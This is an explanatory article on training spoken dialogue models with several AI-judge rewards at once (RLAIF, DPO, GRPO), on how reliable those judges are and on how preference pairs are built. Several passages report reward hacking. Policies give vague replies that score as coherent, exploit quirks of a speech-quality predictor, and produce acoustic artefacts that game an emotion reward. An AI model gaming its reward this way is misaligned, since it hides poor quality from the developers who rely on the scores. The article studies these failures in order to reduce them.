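# Training conversational AI on several AI-feedback rewards at once, and what joint training costs each reward

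## How AI feedback trains a conversational system

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a conversational model on preferences that come from other AI models instead of from people. The model writes several replies to the same context, an automatic judge scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. RLAIF developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters compare the replies. Both methods became common in text chat and have since spread to systems that speak.

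A reply should make sense, sound natural, come through clearly, carry a fitting emotion, arrive at the right moment and do no harm. Developers therefore increasingly train one model on several AI-supplied scores at once. Such a model may not improve as much on each score as it would if trained on that score alone, and whether it does depends a good deal on how it is trained.

The *policy* is the conversational model being trained. Given a context, it assigns a probability to every possible reply. An *AI judge* is any automatic model whose scores replace human ratings, such as a language model that grades replies or a small network that predicts how natural a voice sounds. A *reward signal* is the score an AI judge gives on one quality.

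### From predicting text to answering people

A language model begins as a predictor of the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses the input "alligator and crocodile" to show how far this is from conversation. A pure text predictor should carry on the phrase, while a chat model describes the two animals and compares them. Supervised fine-tuning makes most of the difference. Developers collect questions with good answers, put special markers where each speaker begins, and continue the same next-token training on this smaller and cleaner set. The loss for one example is

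$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is everything before it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model that guesses blindly pays about 10.4 per token, and a model that is certain of the right token pays nothing.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three limits of training by imitation. Good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt to new demands, and qualities like politeness or tone rarely have one correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, which is the reason for using *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of two replies to the same context, with one marked as better.

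To learn from such pairs, most methods assume that each reply has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of reply 1 beating reply 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, this chance is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reply 1 has a 50% chance of winning if the rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher.

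In classical RLHF, developers then fit a separate reward model to the pairs. Next, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximize that model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the supervised model, called the *reference model*. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of reply that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

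### AI judges in place of human raters

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the name RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that people had trained to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model criticised its own reply against a principle drawn at random from a written "constitution" of about ten, rewrote the reply, and repeated this several times. They then used the final rewrites for supervised training.

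In the reinforcement learning stage, the new model produced two replies to each prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which reply better fit a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a single preference model on these machine labels for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness. The system that gave RLAIF its name was therefore already trained for two qualities, at a time when assistants tended to become less helpful as they became safer. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

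*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper first released in 2023, compared the two sources of labels directly, which that experiment had not done. The researchers gave their judge, a large version of the PaLM 2 language model, a context with two candidate replies, and took the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as its preference. Because language models tend to favour one position in the list, they asked twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. They then trained two copies of a much smaller model, one on these labels and one on human labels.

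Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's summaries to the baseline's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between RLAIF and RLHF was not statistically significant on either task. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

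The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model. A language model graded each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average grade, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number. This direct version beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. For dialogue, the judge was the same model as the policy before training. Evaluators gave only one overall ranking or one harmlessness rating per task, so the results show that AI labels can replace human ones for a single broad goal, but they don't show whether one aspect of a reply improved at the expense of another.

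In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, text updated November 2026), Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in the field. A human comparison costs around a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Companies still treat human data as a serious competitive advantage, though. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Bias is the main concern when training on several rewards, because each added judge brings its own. Noise shrinks as labels accumulate, but a judge that favours long replies will favour them in every pair it marks.

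### DPO: learning from stored pairs

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the penalised objective of classical RLHF. That objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply $y$ in context $x$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy:

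$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward quantity is $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, since computing it would mean adding up over every possible reply. But it depends only on the context. In a comparison of two replies to the same context it cancels, and putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for one pair:

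$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better reply and $y_l$ the worse one. The function $g$ is the log ratio of a reply, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

- The left-hand log ratio measures how much more likely the better reply has become since training began. It starts at zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model.
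- The right-hand log ratio measures the same for the worse reply. The bracket therefore holds the distance by which the two have moved apart in the right direction.
- The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy. With a large $\beta$ a small movement already makes the loss low, so the policy stays close to where it was. A small $\beta$ lets it travel further.
- The function $\sigma$ turns the scaled distance into a probability that the better reply wins, and $-\log$ turns that probability into a penalty, which nears zero as the probability nears one.

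For example, a user might say they have just failed a driving test. The better reply is "I'm sorry, what went wrong?" and the worse one is "Driving tests exist in most countries." If the reference model assigns them log-probabilities of −20 and −18, the worse reply is about seven times as likely. At the first step the policy matches the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some updates the policy assigns −19 and −21, which makes the better reply about seven times as likely as the worse one. The better reply's log-probability has risen by 1 and the worse one's has fallen by 3, so the difference between the log-ratios is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is now $-\log \sigma(0.4)$, or 0.513.

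Each update raises the probability of the better reply and lowers that of the worse one, with a weight that shrinks as the policy gets better at ranking the pair. In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.40. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

DPO constrains only the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, not how high they are. Log-probabilities of −22 and −24 would give the same loss of 0.513, even though the better reply would then be less likely than before training. The probability that both replies lose can go to a third reply that no judge has scored.

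### GRPO: learning from fresh replies

DPO trains offline on pairs stored in advance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains online, with the policy writing new replies throughout training and learning from their scores immediately. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm until then, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score in each context. GRPO drops that network and compares replies with one another instead.

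For each context the policy writes a group of $G$ replies, and a judge gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The *advantage* of reply $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation. Suppose eight replies score 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, so the best reply has an advantage of +2, the worst has −1.5, and the two that scored 5 have an advantage of zero. In the simplest version, every token in a reply receives the reply's advantage. If all eight replies had scored 7, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group, whether 7 was a good score or a bad one.

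The update uses a ratio $\rho$ for each token, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the reply. GRPO maximises the average over tokens and replies of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}$$

The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a good reply stops improving the objective once that probability has risen by a fifth, and lowering the probability of a token in a bad reply stops improving it after a fall of a fifth. This limits how far a single batch of scores can move the policy. The KL term again pulls the policy towards the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 replies. The method is not specific to mathematics, and GRPO is now also used for conversation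 and other open-ended writing, with an AI judge supplying the rewards.

### Words first, then sound

A spoken dialogue model has to produce both text and audio, and it can produce them as a sequence of tokens. *Text tokens* represent words, and *speech tokens* are numbers that represent short slices of sound. A decoder turns the speech tokens back into a waveform. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses models of this kind and is the most direct comparison so far of training on one reward and on several. For each slice of sound, its models combine tokens from an audio compressor with one of 5,000 labels from a network that has learned general features of speech.

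The model first transcribes what the user said, then writes the text of its reply, then generates the speech tokens for that text. Because it writes the text before producing the speech, it can voice the same reply in many ways, some clear and some slurred, without changing the words.

In a turn-by-turn system, this happens once per turn. The system waits until the user has finished, so it has access to everything the user said when it replies. A *duplex system* listens and speaks at the same time. The version that Arora and colleagues build on splits both sides of the conversation into two-second blocks. In each block, it transcribes the user's latest speech, writes the next piece of its own text, and produces the next two seconds of sound.

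A duplex system can react much faster, but it may have to start answering while the user is still mid-sentence, and it cannot take back sound it has already played. Timing also becomes a separate quality to judge, because the system can either speak or stay silent in each block. Most judges score complete replies, and it is hard to say what coherence score a two-second fragment should get.

### Why one reward is too narrow

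Suppose a user tells a voice assistant that her dog died this morning. One possible reply is "I'm so sorry. How long did you have him?", spoken in a cheerful tone and a buzzing, indistinct voice. Another is "Dogs are popular pets in many countries", spoken in a warm, clear and natural voice. A language model that reads only the transcripts might score the first reply 9 and the second 2, while a voice-quality predictor that ignores the words might do the reverse. Training on either score alone would push the policy towards a reply with either the wrong words or the wrong voice.

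Training can also worsen any quality that no judge scores. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model protects such a quality, and that penalty treats harmless and harmful changes alike. A judge that scores only coherence, for example, will greatly overrate a well-worded reply with an unbearable tone. Liu and colleagues describe the general problem as reward hacking, in which optimisation favours replies that the judge greatly overrates and may produce repetitive, wordy or exaggerated text that scores well but that people dislike.

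Developers of text systems have reached the same conclusion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews methods that replace one opaque score with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a judge scores separately. These methods usually combine the scores into a single reward with a weighted sum, $r = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$, where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Developers who score more qualities must still decide how to use the scores. With equal weights, the two replies about the dog each get 11 points, so the sum alone gives no basis for choosing between them or for seeking a reply that is good on both counts.

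### Shortfall, regression and the Pareto front

*Single-reward training* is preference training on one reward signal, and *joint training* is preference training of one model on several. The *baseline* is the same model before either kind of training. People who say joint training involves a trade-off may mean either of two different outcomes, so it helps to name each.

A *shortfall* occurs when joint training improves a quality over the baseline, but by less than training on that quality's reward alone does. A *regression* occurs when a model ends up worse than the baseline on some quality. The invented scores below include examples of both, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is better.

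| Model | Coherence | Voice quality | Emotional fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained on coherence only | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Trained on voice quality only | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained on emotional fit only | 5.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Joint training on all three | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

The joint model keeps the whole gain in coherence. Its voice quality improves by 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 under single-reward training, and its emotional fit falls half a point below that of a model with no preference training. The smaller voice gain is still useful to someone who needs a better voice, but the drop in emotional fit means that training has damaged something users already had. Single-reward training can also cause regressions, as the coherence-only model does on emotional fit, so a fair account of joint training's drawbacks has to include the single-reward results as well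 as the baseline.

A model is on the *Pareto front* if no other model in the table is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The baseline is not on the front, because the voice-only model matches it on coherence and emotional fit and beats it on voice. The other four models are on the front, including the joint model with its regression, so a model can be on the front even if it got worse on some quality.

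The front also depends on which models researchers have trained. Suppose a second joint run, with a different mix of data, scored 7.0, 7.0 and 5.0. It would push the first joint model, the coherence-only model and the voice-only model off the front, and it would show that the first joint model's shortfall on voice quality came from its training recipe. There would be good reason to think that the two rewards conflict only if repeated runs failed to reach 7.0 on both coherence and voice at once.

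## The AI judges and how far each can be trusted

Arora and colleagues build their rewards from five automatic measures. A language model scores the coherence of a reply's text, and a second measure tracks repetition in it. The other three assess voice quality, intelligibility and emotion. Each measure covers a small part of what a listener would notice, and a policy can improve its score on every one in ways a listener would dislike.

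### Coherence and repetition

The coherence judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. It takes the conversation so far and the text of a candidate reply, but no audio, and returns a score from 0 to 10 for how coherent and relevant the reply is and how well it fits the context.

A vague reply can easily get a decent score because it rarely contradicts anything. Arora and colleagues found that their trained models gave such replies. In one conversation, a caller mentions a problem she had when she went into teaching. In the original call, the other person asked what grade she taught. The trained model instead answered "Yeah, I think that's true", which is coherent enough but gives her nothing to respond to.

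*AutoBLEU* measures repetition within a reply as the share of its short word sequences that occur more than once. Another reply from the trained model, "Yeah, I know, I know", has four pairs of neighbouring words, two of which are "I know", so its score over pairs is 50%. Arora and colleagues use AutoBLEU as a filter alongside the language model, so a very repetitive reply cannot serve as a preferred example, however high its coherence score. The filter catches the loops that language models sometimes fall into, but it misses "Yeah, I think that's true", in which no pair repeats, even if a policy gives that same answer at every turn. It also penalises some ordinary telephone speech, such as "no, no, no".

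### Voice quality, intelligibility and emotion

*UTMOS* is a neural network that predicts a recording's mean opinion score, the average rating from 1 to 5 that a panel of listeners would give it. Its input does not include the conversation. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), which uses UTMOS as its reward, reports that UTMOS was trained on 14 hours of rated speech from a 2022 competition.

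Recording conditions also affect the score. Moshi, a duplex system from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, gets 3.34 in the tests by Arora and colleagues, while their own model gets 2.16 before preference training. They attribute most of this gap to the voice samples that the systems imitate, which are clean assistant speech for Moshi and old telephone calls for their model. A policy can therefore raise its score by sounding less like a telephone recording, which listeners may well like but which doesn't make the system a better speaker. Researchers now study how such predictors can be gamed, and *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026) offers a benchmark for this.

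*Word error rate* measures whether a machine can transcribe the speech. A speech recogniser converts the audio to text, and a program compares the result with the text that the policy wrote for the reply:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, missing and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the written text. If the text is "How long did you have him?" and the transcript has "them" instead of "him", the rate is one in six, or about 17%. The rate compares the transcript with the policy's own text, so clearly pronounced nonsense gets a perfect 0%.

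To score emotion, Arora and colleagues compare the reply with a recording of what a real person said at the same point in the call. A network called Emo2Vec converts each into a list of numbers representing its emotion, and the score is the similarity of the two lists. Each turn has only one human recording, though there are usually many fitting ways to answer. The teacher's listener sounded curious, so a sympathetic reply might score badly even if the teacher would have liked it just as much. If the numbers also reflect the speaker's voice or the telephone line, the policy can raise its score by copying those.

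The same measures return when Arora and colleagues test the trained models. UTMOS, word error rate and Emo2Vec all serve as both rewards and test metrics, and the test judge for coherence is a smaller model from the same Qwen2.5 family. A policy that has learned to exploit a judge's quirks will keep some of its inflated score in the test. Several other details affect how to read the results:

- The coherence judge in training reads the policy's own text, but the test judge reads a transcript by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Clearer speech can raise the test score for coherence without any change in the words.
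- The chain-of-thought systems generate ten spoken versions of each reply and keep the one with the lowest word error rate, so the reported rate describes the best of ten.
- *Emotion rank* orders all the compared systems by emotional similarity on each utterance and averages their places, with lower being better. A tiny loss of similarity can cost a whole place, and adding a system to the comparison can change everyone's rank.
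- *Win rate* is the share of replies that score above the baseline's, with ties counting half. It inherits any fault in the test judge.
- *ROUGE-L* measures word overlap with the human reply, although two good answers may share no words. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable the text is to GPT-2, an early language model, and bland text does well on it.

### Judges that take in the audio

Several groups have trained judges that accept speech directly and assess more than one aspect of it. The four below all start from Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts text and sound, so they may share some of its errors.

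*SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that compares two spoken answers to a written question. It returns a win, loss or tie, with an explanation, on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness, instruction following and whether the voice has the requested style. Its training data includes 316,544 examples about meaning and only 4,270 about the voice. The researchers made the examples about meaning by taking text replies that GPT-4 had rated and voicing them with seven speech synthesisers. An example about the voice might compare a happy reading with a sad one when the user had asked for a happy one.

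On the four aspects of meaning, SageLM agrees with human labels 82.8% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-4o reading a Whisper transcript. This measure gives half credit when only one side calls a tie. Counting only exact matches, SageLM agrees 71% of the time. On voice style, SageLM is right 83% to 99% of the time, but the test clips were made with the same kind of synthesis as the training clips. When a smaller version of the judge was trained on meaning alone, its accuracy on voice fell from 38% to 30%. Adding the voice examples raised that to 93% and lowered its accuracy on meaning by less than one point.

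Ge and colleagues then compared real answers from two dialogue systems, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. SageLM agreed with people 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, which judged from transcripts, agreed with them 69% of the time. Kimi-Audio's pace and intonation caused many transcription errors, which biased GPT-4o towards Qwen2.5-Omni, although people understood Kimi-Audio without difficulty. Word error rate, when used as a reward, can likewise penalise speech that people understand.

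*Modeling and Benchmarking Spoken Dialogue Rewards with Modality and Colloquialness* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDiaReward, a judge that gives a whole multi-turn conversation a single score. Most of its 11,630 training pairs contain a recording of real people and a synthetic reading of the same words, with the recording labelled as better. In the other 2,250, the same synthesiser reads two scripts, and the one with fillers and fragments is labelled as better than the one in formal written style. SDiaReward orders 97% of test pairs correctly. GPT-4o's audio model gets 98% of the pairs that differ in style right, but only 51% of those that compare human and synthetic speech, which is about chance.

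These labels equate good speech with human speech, but every reply that a policy produces is synthetic. A judge that accurately tells human speech from synthetic speech may not be accurate at ranking two synthetic replies. Lu and colleagues argue that the judge has learned expressiveness and not just artefacts, but their human check casts some doubt on this. On 20 random pairs, people agreed with the dataset's label 77% of the time, well below the judge's 97%. The sample is small, but it suggests that SDiaReward uses cues that listeners either don't notice or don't mind. Its scores also shift with the recording conditions. The better version in each pair scores around +0.8 for YouTube conversations, but the median for scripted studio speech is −0.24. This shift cancels out within a pair from one source, but it distorts comparisons of raw scores across sources.

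For *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes out its reasoning and then scores a spoken exchange from 1 to 5. GPT-4 wrote the 30,000 dialogues in their dataset, synthesisers voiced them, and five human experts checked and adjusted the results. A reply with the wrong content gets 1, one with the right content in the wrong voice gets 3, and one with both right gets 5. This scale therefore weights content above voice, since wrong content loses twice as many points as a wrong voice, and a fitting voice earns nothing if the content is wrong.

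WavReward gives the correct score for 91% of the content examples, but for 74% when the user's mood is only implied. On 120 recorded conversations between people and two real systems, it reaches 81%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o's audio model. Ji and colleagues trained it with GRPO, which worked better than training on correct scores directly. Ge and colleagues got even better results by training on scores with written explanations. In 39 of the 100 outputs they read from a GRPO-trained judge, the explanation contradicted the score.

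A judge of timing must be able to follow both speakers at once. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained one on two-track recordings of duplex conversations. It writes one analysis of whether the reply makes sense and another of turn-taking, which covers errors such as cutting in during a pause, falling silent because the user murmured "uh-huh", and waiting too long to answer. It then gives a single score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

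The training data consists of 6,361 synthetic dialogues, 100 excerpts of people talking to each other and 289 of people talking to machines. Accuracy is 98.5% on similar synthetic dialogues, 87% on human conversations and 77% on human–machine conversations, which matter most for training a policy. Without the real recordings in the training data, accuracy on human–machine conversations falls to 57%.

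Merging the two analyses into one score also loses information. Suppose one reply in a GRPO group is sensible but late, and another is prompt but makes no sense. Both score 0, so GRPO favors neither, even though the written analyses identify different faults. Chen and colleagues suggest using separate scores for meaning and timing, but they have not yet trained a dialogue system with this judge.

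### Are judges better on meaning than on sound?

The accuracy figures for these judges come from different tests, so they don't show whether sound is harder to judge than meaning. An appendix to *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), another paper by much the same team, compares the two on the same replies. The team took 40 prompts for each of two dialogue systems, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and sampled eight spoken replies to nearly every prompt, which gave 318 replies from VITA-Audio and 319 from Kimi-Audio.

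People rated every reply from 1 to 5 on meaning and on sound. They rated meaning using only the transcript, and rated sound using only the audio and ignoring whether the answer was correct. Five AI judges rated the same replies on both. Each table cell gives the figure for meaning, then the figure for sound.

| System and judge | Overall correlation | Ranking within a prompt | Average error | Within one point | Bias |
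|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VITA-Audio** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.89 | 91% / 81% | +0.17 / +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 / 0.26 | 0.50 / 0.09 | 0.87 / 1.05 | 79% / 74% | −0.22 / −0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 1.06 / 1.32 | 70% / 60% | −0.66 / −0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 1.27 | 75% / 65% | −0.70 / −1.09 |
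| GPT-4o Audio | 0.58 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 78% / 82% | −0.26 / +0.53 |
| **Kimi-Audio** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 86% / 88% | −0.26 / −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 1.22 | 79% / 60% | −0.22 / −0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 1.28 | 71% / 56% | −0.57 / −1.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.72 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.23 | 0.82 / 1.16 | 78% / 66% | −0.55 / −0.91 |
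| GPT-4o Audio | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 78% / 84% | −0.18 / +0.45 |

The overall correlation (Pearson) covers all the replies from one system. The ranking column gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking of the replies to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. A positive bias means the judge gives higher scores than people do.

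The column for ranking within a prompt matters for training, because DPO and GRPO both compare replies to the same context. In that column, every judge agrees with people more on meaning than on sound for both systems, with figures from 0.38 to 0.70 on meaning and from 0.09 to 0.51 on sound. Overall correlation doesn't always favour meaning. On Kimi-Audio, GPT-4o Audio does better on sound, and Gemini 3 Flash does about equally well on both. But a judge can get a high overall correlation by recognising which prompts lead to poor speech, which doesn't help it choose among eight replies to the same prompt. A constant bias doesn't affect the choice among those replies, because it shifts all their scores equally.

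Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reward model in their training. When it judged the meaning of VITA-Audio's replies, its ranking agreement with people was 0.50. If ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, this implies that it picks the reply people prefer in about 67% of random pairs. When it judges sound, it does so in about 55%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

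Some of this gap may come from the replies themselves. Human ratings of replies to the same VITA-Audio prompt had a variance of 1.07 on meaning and only 0.39 on sound. For Kimi-Audio the variances were 0.91 and 0.51. Replies that sound nearly alike are hard for anyone to rank, and the agreement tables do not show how well two people would agree. The choice of judge also matters. Gemini 3 Flash reached an agreement of 0.51 on Kimi-Audio's sound, while the other four judges stayed below 0.30. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better-calibrated audio judge might change their findings.

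### Conflicts that come from the judges

A noisy judge can make two qualities seem to compete when they don't. At the accuracies just estimated, 100 pairs labelled for meaning contain 67 correct labels and 33 wrong ones, a difference of 34. For sound, 55 labels are correct and 45 are wrong, a difference of 10. A developer who trains on sound alone can compensate with more pairs, because random errors tend to cancel. In joint training, the same sound labels are combined with a signal more than three times as strong, so sound may improve less. This would look like a conflict between meaning and sound, but better sound labels could remove it.

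Bias in an AI judge can create a conflict between rewards that more data won't fix. Take two recordings of "I'm so sorry. How long did you have him?", addressed to the user whose dog has died. One is soft and slow, and the speech recogniser gets one of its nine words wrong. The other is brisk and flat, and the transcript is perfect. A person understands both easily. The soft recording scores higher on the emotion reward, but the brisk one has the better word error rate, so joint training pushes the policy towards both styles at once. The results would then show a trade-off between emotion and clarity, but only because the recogniser makes mistakes on quiet speech.

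Something similar has happened in emotional speech synthesis. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a text-to-speech model can exploit an ordinary emotion reward by producing acoustic artefacts that score well but make the speech sound worse. Such a run alone would suggest that expressing emotion makes speech less natural. The researchers then trained with a more robust reward model, regularised to bring its scores closer to human perception. In listening tests, the resulting system beat all the baselines on both emotional expressiveness and naturalness, so at least in this case, much of the apparent conflict between the two came from the reward model.

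Speech models can also exploit a reward more crudely. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025), a model abruptly cut its speech short. The researchers made this much rarer by sharpening the reward only gradually and controlling the learning rate more carefully.

Reward hacking also makes single-reward and joint training harder to compare. A policy trained on one judge alone has the most opportunity to exploit that judge's errors, so part of its lead on that judge's score may come from those errors. If joint training scores lower only on the judge used as the reward, listeners may not hear any difference.

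## Sampling replies and building preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs of replies, so developers must first turn the judges' scores into pairs. With one judge this is simple, because the higher-scoring reply is preferred. With several, developers can build separate pairs for each reward or look for pairs that satisfy every reward. Arora and colleagues build them separately, which yields a lot of data but allows pairs in the same dataset to contradict each other.

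### Ten texts and ten recordings of each

The conversations come from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone calls between people. At each turn, the turn-by-turn model generates ten candidate replies as text, picking each token at random from the ten most likely ones. It then generates speech for each text ten times, again sampling at random, so one turn can yield up to 100 recordings. The pairs therefore contain replies that this model could plausibly give. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its pairs from raw user conversations.

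Arora and colleagues then apply a different selection rule for each reward.

| Reward | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the text | Judge's score above 6 and AutoBLEU below 30 | Judge's score below 5, or AutoBLEU above 30 | 51,100 |
| Audio quality | Highest UTMOS | Lowest UTMOS | 32,000 |
| Intelligibility | Lowest word error rate, if it is at most 0.25 | Word error rate at least 0.05 higher | 61,000 |
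| Emotion | Most similar to the human recording | Least similar, if the gap is more than 2% | 21,600 |

They chose the cut-offs for text after plotting all the candidates' scores, which showed a fairly clear gap between coherent and incoherent replies. Texts that score between 5 and 6 and repeat little are left out of both groups. A repetitive text counts as a bad example whatever its coherence score, so these pairs also train the policy to repeat itself less. The judge's prompt includes what the person on the call really said, so the scores may favour replies that resemble the human one.

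The rules for speech differ in how they treat near-ties. The emotion rule drops a text if its ten recordings all score about the same, while the audio-quality rule has no minimum gap and would prefer a recording with a UTMOS of 2.31 over one with 2.30. The intelligibility margin only removes near-ties in replies longer than 20 words, because errors are counted in whole words and one extra error in a shorter reply already adds at least 0.05 to the word error rate.

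The rules for coherence and intelligibility require a preferred reply to meet a fixed standard, while the rules for audio quality and emotion only rank recordings of the same text against one another. If all ten recordings of a text buzz, the one that buzzes least still becomes the preferred example for audio quality.

The dataset has 165,700 pairs, with almost three times as many for intelligibility as for emotion. These proportions result from the thresholds and the spread of the scores, but they affect training because the size of each set acts as a weight once developers pool the sets.

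### Why the words stay the same

In every pair for audio quality, intelligibility or emotion, both recordings are of the same text. If the texts differed, the intelligibility pairs would tend to favour short replies, because "Yeah, right" is easier to transcribe than a nine-word question. The policy could then lower its transcription error rate by saying less.

The effect of fixing the text is visible in the DPO loss. The model writes the text $s$ first and then the speech tokens $a$, so the log-probability of a spoken reply in context $x$ is a sum:

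$$\log \pi(s, a \mid x) = \log \pi(s \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, s)$$

DPO compares the log ratios of the two replies. If both have the same text, the terms for the text cancel, which leaves

$$g(y_w) - g(y_l) = \log \frac{\pi(a_w \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, s)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_l \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid x, s)}$$

The policy can lower this loss only by changing how likely it is to speak the given words in each of the two ways, not by choosing different words.

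This separates words from sound but leaves the qualities of the sound mixed together. The recording with the highest UTMOS may also be the fastest or flattest of the ten, and DPO makes all of its qualities more likely.

### When two rules label the same recordings in opposite ways

This example uses four recordings of the same reply to the user whose dog has died: "I'm so sorry. How long did you have him?" The scores are invented.

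| Recording | UTMOS | Word error rate | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, brisk and flat | 3.2 | 11% | 0.60 |
| B, tender but mumbled | 2.1 | 44% | 0.80 |
| C, gentle and fairly clear | 2.8 | 22% | 0.72 |
| D, gentle but muffled | 2.5 | 33% | 0.68 |

The audio-quality rule ranks A above B because A has the highest UTMOS and B the lowest, while the emotion rule ranks B above A. The intelligibility rule makes A the preferred reply and may pair it with B, C or D, which all have clearly higher error rates.

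If the audio-quality and emotion pairs both enter the training set, their combined loss is $-\log \sigma(z) - \log \sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the gap $g(A) - g(B)$. This sum is smallest at $z = 0$, where training begins, so the two pairs together don't train the policy to favour either reply, and they counteract any later change in the gap. If the intelligibility rule also ranks A above B, the combined loss is smallest when $\sigma(z) = 2/3$, so the policy shifts only partly towards A, the flat delivery.

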